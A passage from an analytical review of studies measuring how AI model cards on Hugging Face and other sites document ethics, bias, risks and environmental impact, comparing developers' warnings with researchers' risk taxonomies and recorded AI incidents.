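The 35% is an average over four very different groups:

- 50 cards for much-downloaded models on Hugging Face.
- 24 GitHub projects that had adopted the model card format.
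- 28 cards from companies.
- 30 GitHub projects that released a model but didn't mention model cards.

Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, and the ordinary GitHub projects rarely did. Nearly all the documentation that discussed them therefore came from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen to write a model card. The team's headline figure would have been 2% if it had read only Hugging Face cards and far above 35% if it had read only company cards.

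Bhat and colleagues suggest that companies may have required this information, and that the GitHub developers may have been personally motivated to give it. The team's search method also helps to explain the gap, because searching GitHub for the phrase "model card" found developers who already knew the format and had decided to use it. Hugging Face applied the label automatically, and in at least four cases its own staff had written the card on the developer's behalf. The team later built and tested a tool that prompts developers to fill in missing sections.

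Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found an even lower figure in a random sample of Hugging Face cards from the same year. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, they drew 378 of the site's 21,902 non-empty cards. Two of the researchers matched each section to the nearest one in the 2019 template, with a kappa of 0.79. Only one of the 378 cards (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

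The researchers give the example of a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. The model could obviously be misused to impersonate him, but its documentation has no ethics section to warn against this.

But the 0.3% figure comes from counting sections, so it probably leaves out warnings under headings such as "Limitations". Counting sections can also overstate how much is documented. Just over half the cards had a section on intended use, but in 31% of all cards that section was empty.

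### What ethics guidelines ask for and cards leave out

Gao and colleagues drew their themes from the documents. Puhlfürß and colleagues started with what experts think developers should document, then looked for it in real cards.

The researchers searched five academic databases for papers on ethical requirements for AI and found 83 that qualified. They drew five at random from each database and added the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, for a total of 26 guidelines. They also read three documentation frameworks: the 2019 model card proposal, IBM's FactSheets and a University of Bristol framework on explaining a model's decisions. For evidence of what developers do, they used three earlier studies, including one by Gao and colleagues and one by Bhat and colleagues, and read ten model cards themselves.

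Five of the ten cards came from a pool of 22 that the earlier studies had singled out for praise. The other five came from the 30 top trending models on Hugging Face in early 2025. The ten cards covered large language models such as Falcon-180B, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative.

They derived 43 requirements from this material, each an instruction to the developer, such as "Provide risk assessment for model usage". They grouped the requirements into four themes with three sub-themes each. They found 15 of the 43 in at least one of the ten cards and the other 28 in none.

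| Theme and sub-themes | Requirements | In at least one card | Examples found in no card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: accuracy; safety and security; auditability | 12 | 5 | Protecting the privacy of people in the data; certification |
| Transparency: communicating capabilities; explainability; traceability | 12 | 6 | Trade-offs between competing goals; how the model explains its output |
| Empowerment: user autonomy; consent and control; liability | 10 | 1 | How people can have their data deleted; how to contest a harmful result |
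| Beneficence: fairness; benefit to society; benefit to the environment | 9 | 3 | Methods for detecting bias; measured environmental impact |

Developers most often met the requirements that were least specific to ethics. All ten cards described the training data, tests or results, and all ten linked to further documentation, which the researchers don't consider an ethical requirement. Most included example code for running the model, and nearly all described its intended uses, but fewer discussed its limitations.

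Almost all of the five praised cards discussed bias and weak performance, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found no full risk assessment. Four of the five also advised users on how to reduce risk, which none of the five trending cards did. Only the CTRL card, which had already impressed Bhat and colleagues, described both an audit and measures to make the model safer, and no other card described either. Together, the ten cards covered 15 of the requirements, but the nine other than CTRL covered 13.

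None of the cards met any of the four requirements on fairness. Developers warned that their models might be biased but didn't explain how they had looked for bias or tried to remove it. The cards also had nothing on user autonomy, such as how a person could overrule the model's prediction.

Part of the gap comes from the template. The 2019 model card proposal covers 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer who followed it perfectly would still miss more than half. IBM's FactSheets cover 24, and the Commission's checklist covers 34.

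Some of the requirements also seem better suited to a finished product than to a model. The guidelines were mostly about whole AI systems, and Puhlfürß and colleagues assumed that what applies to a model is a subset of what applies to a system, so they removed items such as accessibility. But they kept one on telling users that they are dealing with an AI and another on how developers log users' interactions. The developer of a downloadable sentiment classifier often has no contact with its eventual users, so the company that builds the product would have to address both items. Their absence from a model card isn't good evidence that its author neglected ethics.

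Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat model cards partly as marketing, since the cards emphasise capabilities that make a model look better than its competitors. A simpler explanation also fits the pattern, which is that developers write down what they already know from building the model. The researchers didn't ask any developers. One author did most of the coding in each round, so the study doesn't measure how often a second reader would have found a requirement that the first missed.

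Ten cards are also too few to estimate how common an omission is. Even if they had been a random sample, a requirement missing from all ten could appear in about a quarter of cards generally. The omissions are more informative in the five cards chosen because earlier researchers had admired them.

### Ninety popular cards in 2025

Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, read a larger set of cards in April 2025: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from the data science site Kaggle, 10 from Nvidia's model catalogue and 10 from Google's Model Garden. They chose the most downloaded, liked, popular or trending models on each site, depending on how the site let them sort. The sample again mixes foundation models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, with small tools that track hands or read number plates.

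| What the card contained | Cards out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Known limitations | 38 |
| Any risk, including misuse | 34 |
| Measures to reduce those risks | 4 |
| Possible bias or unfairness | 22 |
| Measures to reduce bias | 5 |
| Safety or security measures | 13 |
| Privacy concerns or measures | 11 |
| Declaration of compliance with regulations | 0 |

Only 13 of the 90 cards had a section called "Ethical Considerations" or something similar. Most developers who raised ethical issues put them in separate sections on subjects such as privacy, safety or misuse. Mehraj and colleagues think the developers did this to draw more attention to these subjects.

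The sites differed as much as they had in Bhat and colleagues' sample. Nvidia's cards were the most complete and had standard pages on bias, privacy and safety. Six of them described how the company handled requests to correct or remove personal data, which is relevant to European privacy law. The Kaggle cards had little beyond a description of the model and instructions for using it. Google invented the format, but the cards for its seven Gemini models contained less than those for its three openly downloadable Gemma models. The researchers read only the cards in Google's Model Garden, so this comparison doesn't cover anything the company published elsewhere.

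Some counts differ between the paper's text and its table. The count for bias is 23 cards in the text and 22 in the table, and the count for privacy is 8 in the text and 11 in the table. The count for risk is 13 in the text and 34 in the table, apparently because the table uses a broader definition that includes misuse. These differences don't change the overall picture. The table has no row for labour or energy use. Mehraj and colleagues built their list of ethical issues from what they found in the cards, so it isn't clear whether those subjects were absent or had no category.

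Developers mention problems much more often than they describe measures against them. They mentioned risks in 34 cards and measures against them in 4. For bias, the figures were 22 and 5, so fewer than one in four developers who raised the problem described doing anything about it. In Bhat and colleagues' older sample, 35% of documents raised the problem and fewer than 10% described measures against it, a ratio of less than three in ten.

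Gao and colleagues found that 43% of their documents included ways to reduce risk, which seems to contradict this. But all of their documents mentioned ethics, while the other two studies included many that didn't. They probably also counted advice to downstream developers, such as telling them to test the model before using it. A reader can distinguish this advice, which leaves the work to someone else, from an account of work already done, but both may appear as "mitigation" in a table of percentages.

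### Why the percentages do not form a trend

The most recent hand-checked sample covers only 18 model cards, all for popular models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied what makes Hugging Face models popular, using data from February 2026. The researchers also searched the 18 cards for content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and found some in 12. One was the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias.

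| Study | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, 2022 | 378 random cards on Hugging Face | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Bhat and colleagues, 2022 | 50 much-downloaded cards on Hugging Face | Any discussion of ethics or bias | 2% |
| Mehraj and colleagues, 2025 | 90 popular cards on four sites | Possible bias or unfairness | 24% |
| Mehraj and colleagues, 2025 | The same 90 cards | Any risk, including misuse | 38% |
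| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 18 popular cards on Hugging Face | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

In these figures, ethics disclosure appears to rise from almost nothing to two thirds of cards in under four years, but much of that rise could be due to broader definitions. Wu and colleagues counted statements of intended use, and 52% of the cards in the 2022 random sample already had a section for those, though many of the sections were empty. Some of the rise may be real, since Hugging Face introduced its fuller template during this period.

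The 18 cards were also unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with under 500 for all the popular models in the study. Even a random sample of 18 cards would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 87%.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to apply one codebook to the same population of models at two dates, with enough cards at each date to detect a change. This would take a lot of reading on a site with more than two million models. Hand reading is better suited to questions about what a statement means, such as whether a warning about bias names a group, or whether "we address risks" refers to anything the developer did. Researchers can answer those questions by reading a few hundred documents, or occasionally just one, as with the CTRL card.

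Researchers have done almost all of this reading on model cards and README files for open models, many of them small. They have only recently begun to apply the same methods to the longer documents that frontier developers publish. *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards* (Cyrek, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in communication, uses thematic analysis to examine how developers present new capabilities and risks in system cards, which it calls an understudied genre.

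## What automated counts of model cards show

Most models on Hugging Face come with no written account of their risks. Automated counts find one for between 2% and 17% of models, and much of that variation arises because the programs differ in how they recognise a relevant section and which models they include in the total. One recent count found ethical considerations for exactly 0% of models, almost certainly because the tool was faulty. These programs can cover hundreds of thousands of models, but only a tiny fraction are foundation models.

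### How a program recognises a section

A program can download a model card, split it at the headings and sort the sections by topic. The simplest way to sort them is to match keywords in the headings, so that anything headed "Limitations" counts as a limitations section. But developers choose their own headings, and some don't describe the text below them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) therefore also searched the text under each heading. Their program classed a section as environmental if it mentioned carbon dioxide, even when the heading was "Model Trained Using AutoTrain".

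Searching the full text finds more sections, including some that don't belong. A card for a model that predicts air quality could mention carbon dioxide repeatedly without giving the model's own emissions. The program placed 89.51% of sections in some category, and Liang and colleagues offer this as evidence that the method is reliable, but the percentage only measures how many sections contained a keyword. Someone would have to read a sample of the sections to estimate how many went into the wrong category.

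A program can also check the card's metadata, which has an optional field for carbon emissions. This check is quick and leaves little room for misreading, but it misses developers who report emissions only in the card's text. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), a study of open-source software (OSS), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues checked both the field and the text.

Programs also need a rule for when a section counts as filled. Some software libraries create a card with the standard headings and put "More information needed" under them. A program that only checks for headings would treat an empty risk section as filled. Chakraborti and colleagues deleted such stock phrases before checking whether anything was left. One of these phrases is a recommendation that users should know about the model's risks, biases and limitations, but it doesn't name any, so a keyword search could easily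 count it as a disclosure.

### What 32,111 cards contained in 2022

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found documentation for a similar share of models, 40%, in the same year.

Liang and colleagues found a training section in 74.3% of these 32,111 cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Only 639 cards, or 2.0%, had a section on environmental impact.

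Of those 639 sections, 542 (85%) matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and automatically write part of its card. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total, whose environmental section a person may have written. Liang and colleagues welcome the automatic figures because they help people compare the footprints of two models, but the figures are poor evidence of how many developers thought about the environment.

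After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues also estimated that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section rose by about 0.2 points. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so recent uploads soon outnumbered the older, better-documented ones.

The most popular models had much fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section, 47% an evaluation section and 9% an environmental section. Their cards averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Limitations sections were much less common among the 1,000 most downloaded models, at 22%, not far above the 17% for all cards. Good documentation could make models more popular, or popularity could lead developers to write better documentation. Liang and colleagues tested the first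 possibility separately by adding cards to 42 models.

The researchers also used topic modelling to examine what developers had written in these sections. A program converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped sentences with similar numbers. The researchers merged related groups and gave each a name. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed shortcomings of the data, and 27% discussed shortcomings of the model. These included social problems, such as biases inherited from an older model, and technical ones, such as the maximum length of text that a model can process.

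The 17.4% figure is too broad to measure ethics disclosure because it counts a section about text length the same as one about racial bias. It also leaves out warnings elsewhere on the card. Of the sections on a model's uses, 8% included a warning about misuse or unsuitable uses, compared with 45% for the 100 most downloaded models.

Disclaimers were also more common for the top 100 models, appearing in 89% of their limitations sections compared with 12% of all limitations sections. A typical disclaimer was that a model was not for production use, or that it should not be used for clinical diagnosis.

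### 456,545 models in 2024

Chakraborti and colleagues collected their data on 15 June 2024, when Hugging Face had 700,072 models. They kept 456,545 that seemed ready to use, for example because the site offered sample code for loading them. They left out gated models, which require permission to download, if the files or editing history were private. This may have excluded some important foundation models, because developers such as Meta have released major models as gated.

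The researchers checked the cards with a scanner built by Hugging Face's ethics team and counted models without a card as having no documentation. They found that 15.9% of the models had an evaluation section and 2.2%, or roughly 10,000 models, had a section on risks, biases and limitations. Only 0.7% reported carbon emissions, and about 0.1% had all three.

Individuals uploaded 88% of the models, and most worked without outside contributions. Hugging Face recommends three roles for writing a card, which are hard for one hobbyist to fill. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend simpler tools and clearer priorities for small teams. Only about 5% of the models supported an application on the site, so many of the missing risk sections would have had few readers.

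The researchers then asked whether developers who evaluate their models also document risks. This required models whose size and training data were public, which left 7,092. (The paper's abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) Of these models, 23.2% had an evaluation section, 7.9% had a risk section and 2.0% reported emissions.

The paper used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one feature while the others stay the same. Models with an evaluation section had 2.5 times the odds of having a risk section. The paper describes such models as 149.2% more likely to document risks, but that figure is the increase in odds, not probability. If a model without an evaluation section had a 6% chance of having a risk section, the same model with one would have about a 14% chance.

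Evaluation may lead developers to discover problems that they then report, or some developers may be more conscientious and fill in the whole card. The results for carbon emissions favour the second explanation. The odds of a risk section were almost nine times as high for models that reported emissions, even though measuring a model's energy use doesn't reveal whether it is biased. Chakraborti and colleagues interpret this association as a sign of general ethical awareness.

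The share of models with a risk section did not differ significantly between fields of use. Models trained on medical, legal or financial data were no more likely than others to have one, although mistakes in those fields can be especially harmful.

A further analysis covered 789 of these models that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. More accurate models were less likely to have a risk section, with 53% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Models from companies were also less likely to have one than models from individuals. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that competing on performance alone can weaken developers' accountability. But only about 69 of the models (8.7%) had a risk section, which is too few to estimate the effects of two dozen features with much confidence, so the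 result needs confirmation on another leaderboard.

### A count of ethics sections and a check by hand

García-Barceló, Tomás and Mazón analysed 61,665 model cards for *Ethical documentation of open-source AI models* (2026) and found an ethics section in 16.8%, or about 10,400 cards, according to Xu, Wang and Tan in *ES-Trace* (2026). The recurring topics were responsible use, bias and fairness, and risk and safety.

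The newer figure is far above the 0.3% that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found in their random sample from 2022, but they looked for a section matching "Ethical Considerations" in the 2019 template. Hugging Face's current template doesn't use that heading, so the difference probably reflects a broader definition as well as any real improvement. If the newer figure includes sections with only placeholder text, the share with real content is lower.

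Reading model documentation by hand provides some reassurance that the low counts aren't just a product of poor software. *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Nardone, Canfora and Di Penta, 2026) extended an earlier study, *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, by Pepe, Nardone and colleagues. The 2026 study used manual reading of the documentation for samples of the most downloaded models and compared 2023 with 2024. Even after more than a year, developers disclosed little about training data, possible bias and licences.

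They also looked for terms of use that forbid illegal or unethical uses, or uses beyond a model's abilities, and found them for only a small share of models, which belonged to a few families. A few developers who attach the same terms to every version of a model could therefore account for much of a site-wide count. The study's only automated part compared the models' licences with those of software projects that used them, and found several possible violations.

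### A count of exactly zero

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, the model it builds on and its licence. The idea comes from software security, where companies list their software's components so they can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version also has fields for information from the model card, including limitations and ethical considerations.

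Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, began with 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each through a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The generator produces an inventory from a model's card and metadata, and the researchers counted the fields it had filled.

Of the 97,940 models, 16.7% had an entry in the limitations field and 9.8% had one in the safety risk field. The ethical considerations field was empty for all of them.

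This result is very hard to take literally. It would mean that none of these fairly popular models had any ethical considerations on its card, but García-Barceló and colleagues found an ethics section in one card in six. Six other model-card fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were also empty for every model. Yet just over half of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled had an intended-use section, though many of those sections were blank.

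A fault in how the generator transfers information would explain all seven zeros. The generator needs a rule for each field, such as "copy the text under 'Limitations' into the limitations field". If its programmers wrote no rule for ethical considerations, or wrote one that relied on a heading nobody uses, the field would stay empty however much a developer had written. The results don't prove this, but checking the generator's code could settle it.

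Statistical correction can't rescue a measurement like this. If the generator never fills the field, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. With an observed share of 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes:

true share = (0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1) = 0 / 0

This has no answer. The generator would produce the same zero if 1% of cards had an ethics section or if 90% did.

Erfan and colleagues checked a sample of 100 inventories by hand against the generator's own score reports. This confirmed that they had recorded the scores correctly, but it couldn't show whether the generator had missed a section, because the score report would have omitted it too. Running the generator on ten cards known to contain an ethics section would have been a better test.

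The results also include the opposite error. The description field was filled for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A result at or near 0% or 100% across so many developers is a good reason to check the tool before drawing conclusions about the developers.

ALOHA, another tool that generates these inventories from Hugging Face cards, has had similar trouble. In a study cited by Xu and colleagues, its developers attributed 99.18% of the missing fields to information that was either absent from the card or in a section that ALOHA didn't map to any field. A count of missing fields therefore mixes gaps in disclosure, which model developers can fix by writing more, with mapping failures that only the tool's programmers can fix. Erfan and colleagues call for both better model cards and better checks on the inventories, and the checks look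 more urgent for the ethics field.

### Why 2.2%, 16.8% and 17.4% can all be right

| Count | Date of data | Models or cards in the total | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Training section | 74.3% |
| | | | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| | | | Evaluation section | 15.4% |
| | | | Environmental section | 2.0% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models, with or without cards | Evaluation section, without placeholders | 15.9% |
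| | | | Risk section, without placeholders | 2.2% |
| | | | Carbon emissions | 0.7% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 7,092 models with public data and known size | Risk section, without placeholders | 7.9% |
| García-Barceló and colleagues | Published 2026 | 61,665 cards | Ethics section | 16.8% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | Limitations field in a generated inventory | 16.7% |
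| | | | Safety risk field | 9.8% |
| | | | Ethical considerations field | 0%, probably a tool error |

Liang and colleagues' 17.4% is a share of cards, while the 2.2% is a share of models, many of which may have had no card. Dividing by all 74,970 models on the site would have lowered the 17.4% to about 7.5%.

Placeholder text can explain much of the remaining difference. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 430 have cards, and 75 of those cards have a section on risks or limitations, but 53 of these sections contain only placeholder text. A researcher who counts headings would correctly report that 17.4% of cards have such a section. One who counts models with real text in that section would correctly report 2.2% of all models.

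The actual studies differ in other ways, so the example shows only that the figures are compatible. Chakraborti and colleagues say that their rate was much lower than the 2022 rate even when they divided by the number of models with cards. They link this to having removed placeholder text. But the site had also grown more than ninefold, and limitations sections had already been getting rarer in 2022. Running the same program on both sets of cards would show how much each factor contributed.

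The 16.8% and 17.4% count different things, so neither confirms the other, although they are nearly identical. A section on maximum text length would count in the 2022 study but presumably not as an ethics section, while a section on responsible use could count as ethics without mentioning a limitation. The 61,665 cards are also only part of what was on the site, and how researchers choose cards can change the result greatly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards for various kinds of models and found evaluation metrics in over 90% and descriptions of unsuitable uses in roughly 60%.

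### What the counts can show about foundation models

A percentage for all of Hugging Face contains almost no information about foundation models. Even if all 186 foundation model releases in Reuel and colleagues' study had been among the 456,545 models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, they would have made up 0.04% of the total. The overall figure would have been about 2.2% whether all of their developers had written risk sections or none had.

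Counts of popular models are somewhat more relevant. Erfan and colleagues started with nearly three million models, of which only 3.3% had more than 100 downloads. Removing the rest excludes many experiments and abandoned projects, but the remaining 97,940 must still include many fine-tuned and compressed versions of other people's models. The top 100 models in 2022 are a better comparison, although that list is old and mixes early foundation models with smaller tools.

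Links to research papers may also help separate original models from casual uploads. In Erfan and colleagues' data, 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset had something in the limitations field, compared with 7% of models with neither. The generator may have missed some limitations sections, but that would explain so large a gap only if it missed them much more often in one group than in the other. Many small academic models also have papers, so the 49% isn't an estimate for foundation models.

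The site-wide counts are more useful for studying what happens after a foundation model's release, when other developers adapt it and upload their own versions. Some of these developers pass on the original model's warnings. For example, Liang and colleagues quote a card that says the model may have the same biases as BERT. But only 2.2% of usable models had a risk section in 2024, so people who chose an adapted version would usually have had to find the original model's card to learn about its risks.

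## How developers' warnings compare with researchers' concerns and recorded harms

Developers who write about risk on Hugging Face mostly warn of biased or offensive output and technical failures. They seldom mention fraud or other deliberate misuse, which made up over a fifth of the incidents in a large database of AI harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison by using a language model to sort developers' warnings and reported incidents into the same categories as risks from the research literature. The warnings come from about 2% of the site's model cards and concern models of every size, few of which are foundation models.

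### Building the catalog

Rao and colleagues downloaded a snapshot of Hugging Face in July 2024 that contained 765,973 model repositories and 461,181 model cards. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and found 64,116 cards with at least one. Many of these sections were identical, so they kept one copy of each, from the card with the most downloads, which left 2,672 cards.

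GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then listed the risks in each section as short phrases that start with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". In a sample of 50 cards, its lists agreed with those of human annotators 90% of the time. A program removed phrases that closely resembled others in wording and meaning, which left 3,588. One author removed more repeats by hand, and another checked the deletions. They kept a specific version of a general risk if it added information, and ended with 2,863 risks.

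GPT-4o also assigned each risk to a category three times, and the researchers kept a category that came up at least twice. Its choices matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The same method scored 83% on a larger set of research risks that other people had already labelled.

Rao and colleagues later reviewed the whole catalog by hand and judged that under 1% of the risks were in the wrong category. That is much better than 84%, perhaps because the reviewers could see GPT-4o's answer and many risks fit more than one category. For example, a reviewer could reasonably accept either category for the risk from an ideal system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators", which human coders had put under system failures and GPT-4o had put under malicious use.

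### Empty and copied risk sections

Most of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had no useful text in it. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's placeholder for details unfilled. Most of another 1,465 only referred readers to a different card.

| | October 2022 | Share of cards | July 2024 | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cards | 32,111 | 100% | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 5,546 | 17.3% | 64,116 | 13.9% |
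| Cards with substantive text in it | 4,179 | 13.0% | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Distinct texts, each counted once | 322 | 1.0% | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The count of 9,668 cards in 2024 is close to the roughly 10,000 models with a real risk section that Chakraborti and colleagues found a month earlier using a different program. The agreement makes the 2.1% figure more credible than a single automated count would.

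The 14% is easier to misread. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool for writing risk reports, describes it as the share of cards that mention risks, and adds that 96% of those cards copied their text from a small set. But most of the copies were identical only because they were unfilled templates. Among the 9,668 cards with substantive text, at least 72% had the same text as another card.

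For 2022, Rao and colleagues used the same snapshot as Liang and colleagues but give two totals for cards with a risk section, 5,546 in their methods and 4,546 in their results. The table uses 5,546, which is the basis for the fall from 17% to 14% that they report and is close to Liang and colleagues' count of limitations sections. With 4,546, the 2022 share would be 14.2%, and there would be almost no fall.

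Whichever total is right, the share of cards with substantive text fell sharply, to 2.1% in under two years. The number of cards with substantive text roughly doubled, but the number of all cards grew fourteenfold. The 4,179 in the table is the lower total minus 367 sections without risk information. Using the higher total would give 5,179, or 16% of cards.

The spread of Hugging Face's 2022 template, which includes a risk heading, is a likelier explanation for the decline in risk reporting than the one Rao and colleagues suggest. They suggest that more new models were adaptations whose developers reused the original model's risk section. Reuse could explain a shortage of original text, but a card with a reused section would still count as having one. Copying had also become less common among cards with substantive text, falling from 13 cards per distinct text in 2022 to fewer than 4 in 2024.

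### The DeepMind and MIT taxonomies

Rao and colleagues sorted the risks using two taxonomies. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, combines earlier lists of harms into six areas. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), led from MIT, adapts an earlier DeepMind taxonomy, adds a seventh domain for failures of the AI system itself, and divides the seven domains into 24 subdomains.

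| DeepMind area | MIT domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity | An image generator draws only Christian churches when asked for a house of worship |
| Misinformation | Misinformation | News outlets report an explosion at the Pentagon because of a generated image |
| Information and safety | Privacy and security | A model leaks private images from its training data |
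| Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse | Someone makes deepfakes cheaply and in large numbers |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Human-computer interaction | A person comes to trust a chatbot, which nudges them into unsafe behaviour |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Socioeconomic and environmental | A company underpays the people who label its data |
| No equivalent | AI system safety, failures and limitations | A model makes errors on unfamiliar input |

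Over 62% of developers' risks fell under representation and toxicity in the DeepMind taxonomy, compared with 44% under discrimination and toxicity in the MIT taxonomy, which has the extra domain. The difference came from risks such as poor results on long texts, which GPT-4o had grouped with bias because the DeepMind taxonomy had no better category for them. Rao and colleagues used the MIT taxonomy for their main comparison.

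The researcher-identified risks came from the repository that Slattery and colleagues compiled from published frameworks. At the time, it held 967 risks from 43 frameworks. It has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains.

### Three sources by category

Rao and colleagues took recorded harms from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed. Contributors submit media reports, and volunteer editors group those about the same event. In January 2025 the database had 869 incidents from 4,406 reports.

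| MIT domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | not stated | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | not stated | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
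| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first two domains together make up about 40% of researchers' concerns, calculated by subtracting the figures given for the other five. They make up 81% of developers' warnings and 51% of incidents, so developers were right to take them seriously. Over half of the warnings about discrimination and toxicity concern unfair treatment or misrepresentation of groups. Some warnings are very specific, such as "biases toward anime female characters", while others, such as "makes mistakes", could apply to any model.

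Developers' warnings about system failures tend to come from building and testing their models. One developer notes that a language model has trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens, the short pieces it divides text into. An incident in the same category involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Both systems failed to work reliably, but a better model card for the language model would not have prevented the warehouse injuries.

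Misuse has the largest gap in the other direction. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A related warning in the catalog, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces", which could also appear in an advertisement. The warning would be more useful to companies if it stated that criminals could use the model to impersonate real people.

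Researchers gave misuse a 17% share, much more than developers did. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook it, but the evidence is weaker for researchers. For this comparison, the team used the repository's existing human labels, but GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When GPT-4o disagreed with the repository's human labels, it chose malicious use more often than any other domain. Part of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents could therefore come from the labelling. The 18-point gap between developers and incidents is harder to explain this way.

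Researchers gave 6% of their attention to leaks of sensitive information and another 6% to attacks on AI systems. Leaks made up 7% of incidents and attacks 1%. Developers gave the two subjects just 3% combined, although they are often the only people who know what personal data went into training.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm includes job losses, concentration of power, the devaluation of creative work and pollution from data centres. It accounted for 18% of the risks researchers described, 4% of recorded incidents and under 2% of developers' warnings. Environmental harm alone made up 3% of researchers' risks and no more than 0.3% of developers' warnings. A hobbyist who adapts a small model may have little to say about the concentration of economic power, but could report the computing time used.

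The mix of warnings also changed between the two snapshots. In 2022, system failures were the most common subject and discrimination came second, but by 2024 they had swapped places. The share for misinformation fell by two thirds. Misuse rose fourfold and privacy sixfold, which Rao and colleagues link to the growing number of models that handle images and other media. But the 2022 data contained only 474 distinct risks, so both increases started from small numbers, probably about five risks for misuse and two or three for privacy.

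### What the incident record misses

An incident reaches the database only if someone notices it, reports it publicly and submits it. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. They note that both define an incident as a single event, whereas harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking or damage to the climate, rarely come from one. They also note that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overrepresented, and that outsiders may never hear of problems a company finds during development.

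The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which automatically sorts the incidents in the AI Incident Database, shows no more than three in any year in the socioeconomic and environmental domain. The count is low mainly because it is hard to turn a gradual change in wages or emissions into a news story about one AI system. It is therefore poor evidence that such harm is rare, and can't justify leaving the subject off model cards.

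The incident shares also depend on the date and on who classifies the incidents. Another automatic classification, published on the AI Incident Database website, has 283 incidents of misuse, 261 system failures and 219 cases of discrimination or toxicity. Misuse is the most common category there, whereas discrimination was the most common in Rao and colleagues' classification. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's data, misuse makes up 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. The initiative also found that the share from fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from unreliable systems fell. TIME reported that misinformation and discrimination incidents decreased in 2025, while those arising from people's interactions with chatbots increased.

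These labels come from language models, and the evidence for their accuracy is limited. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently sorted ten incidents and then resolved their disagreements. Most of the eight language models tested agreed with the final domain labels about as often as the experts had first agreed with each other. With only ten incidents, changing one label changes the agreement rate by ten percentage points. Even so, Rao and colleagues' 22% for misuse is the lowest available estimate and is now out of date, so the gap with developers' warnings has probably widened unless the warnings have changed too.

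### Whether developers could have foreseen the harm

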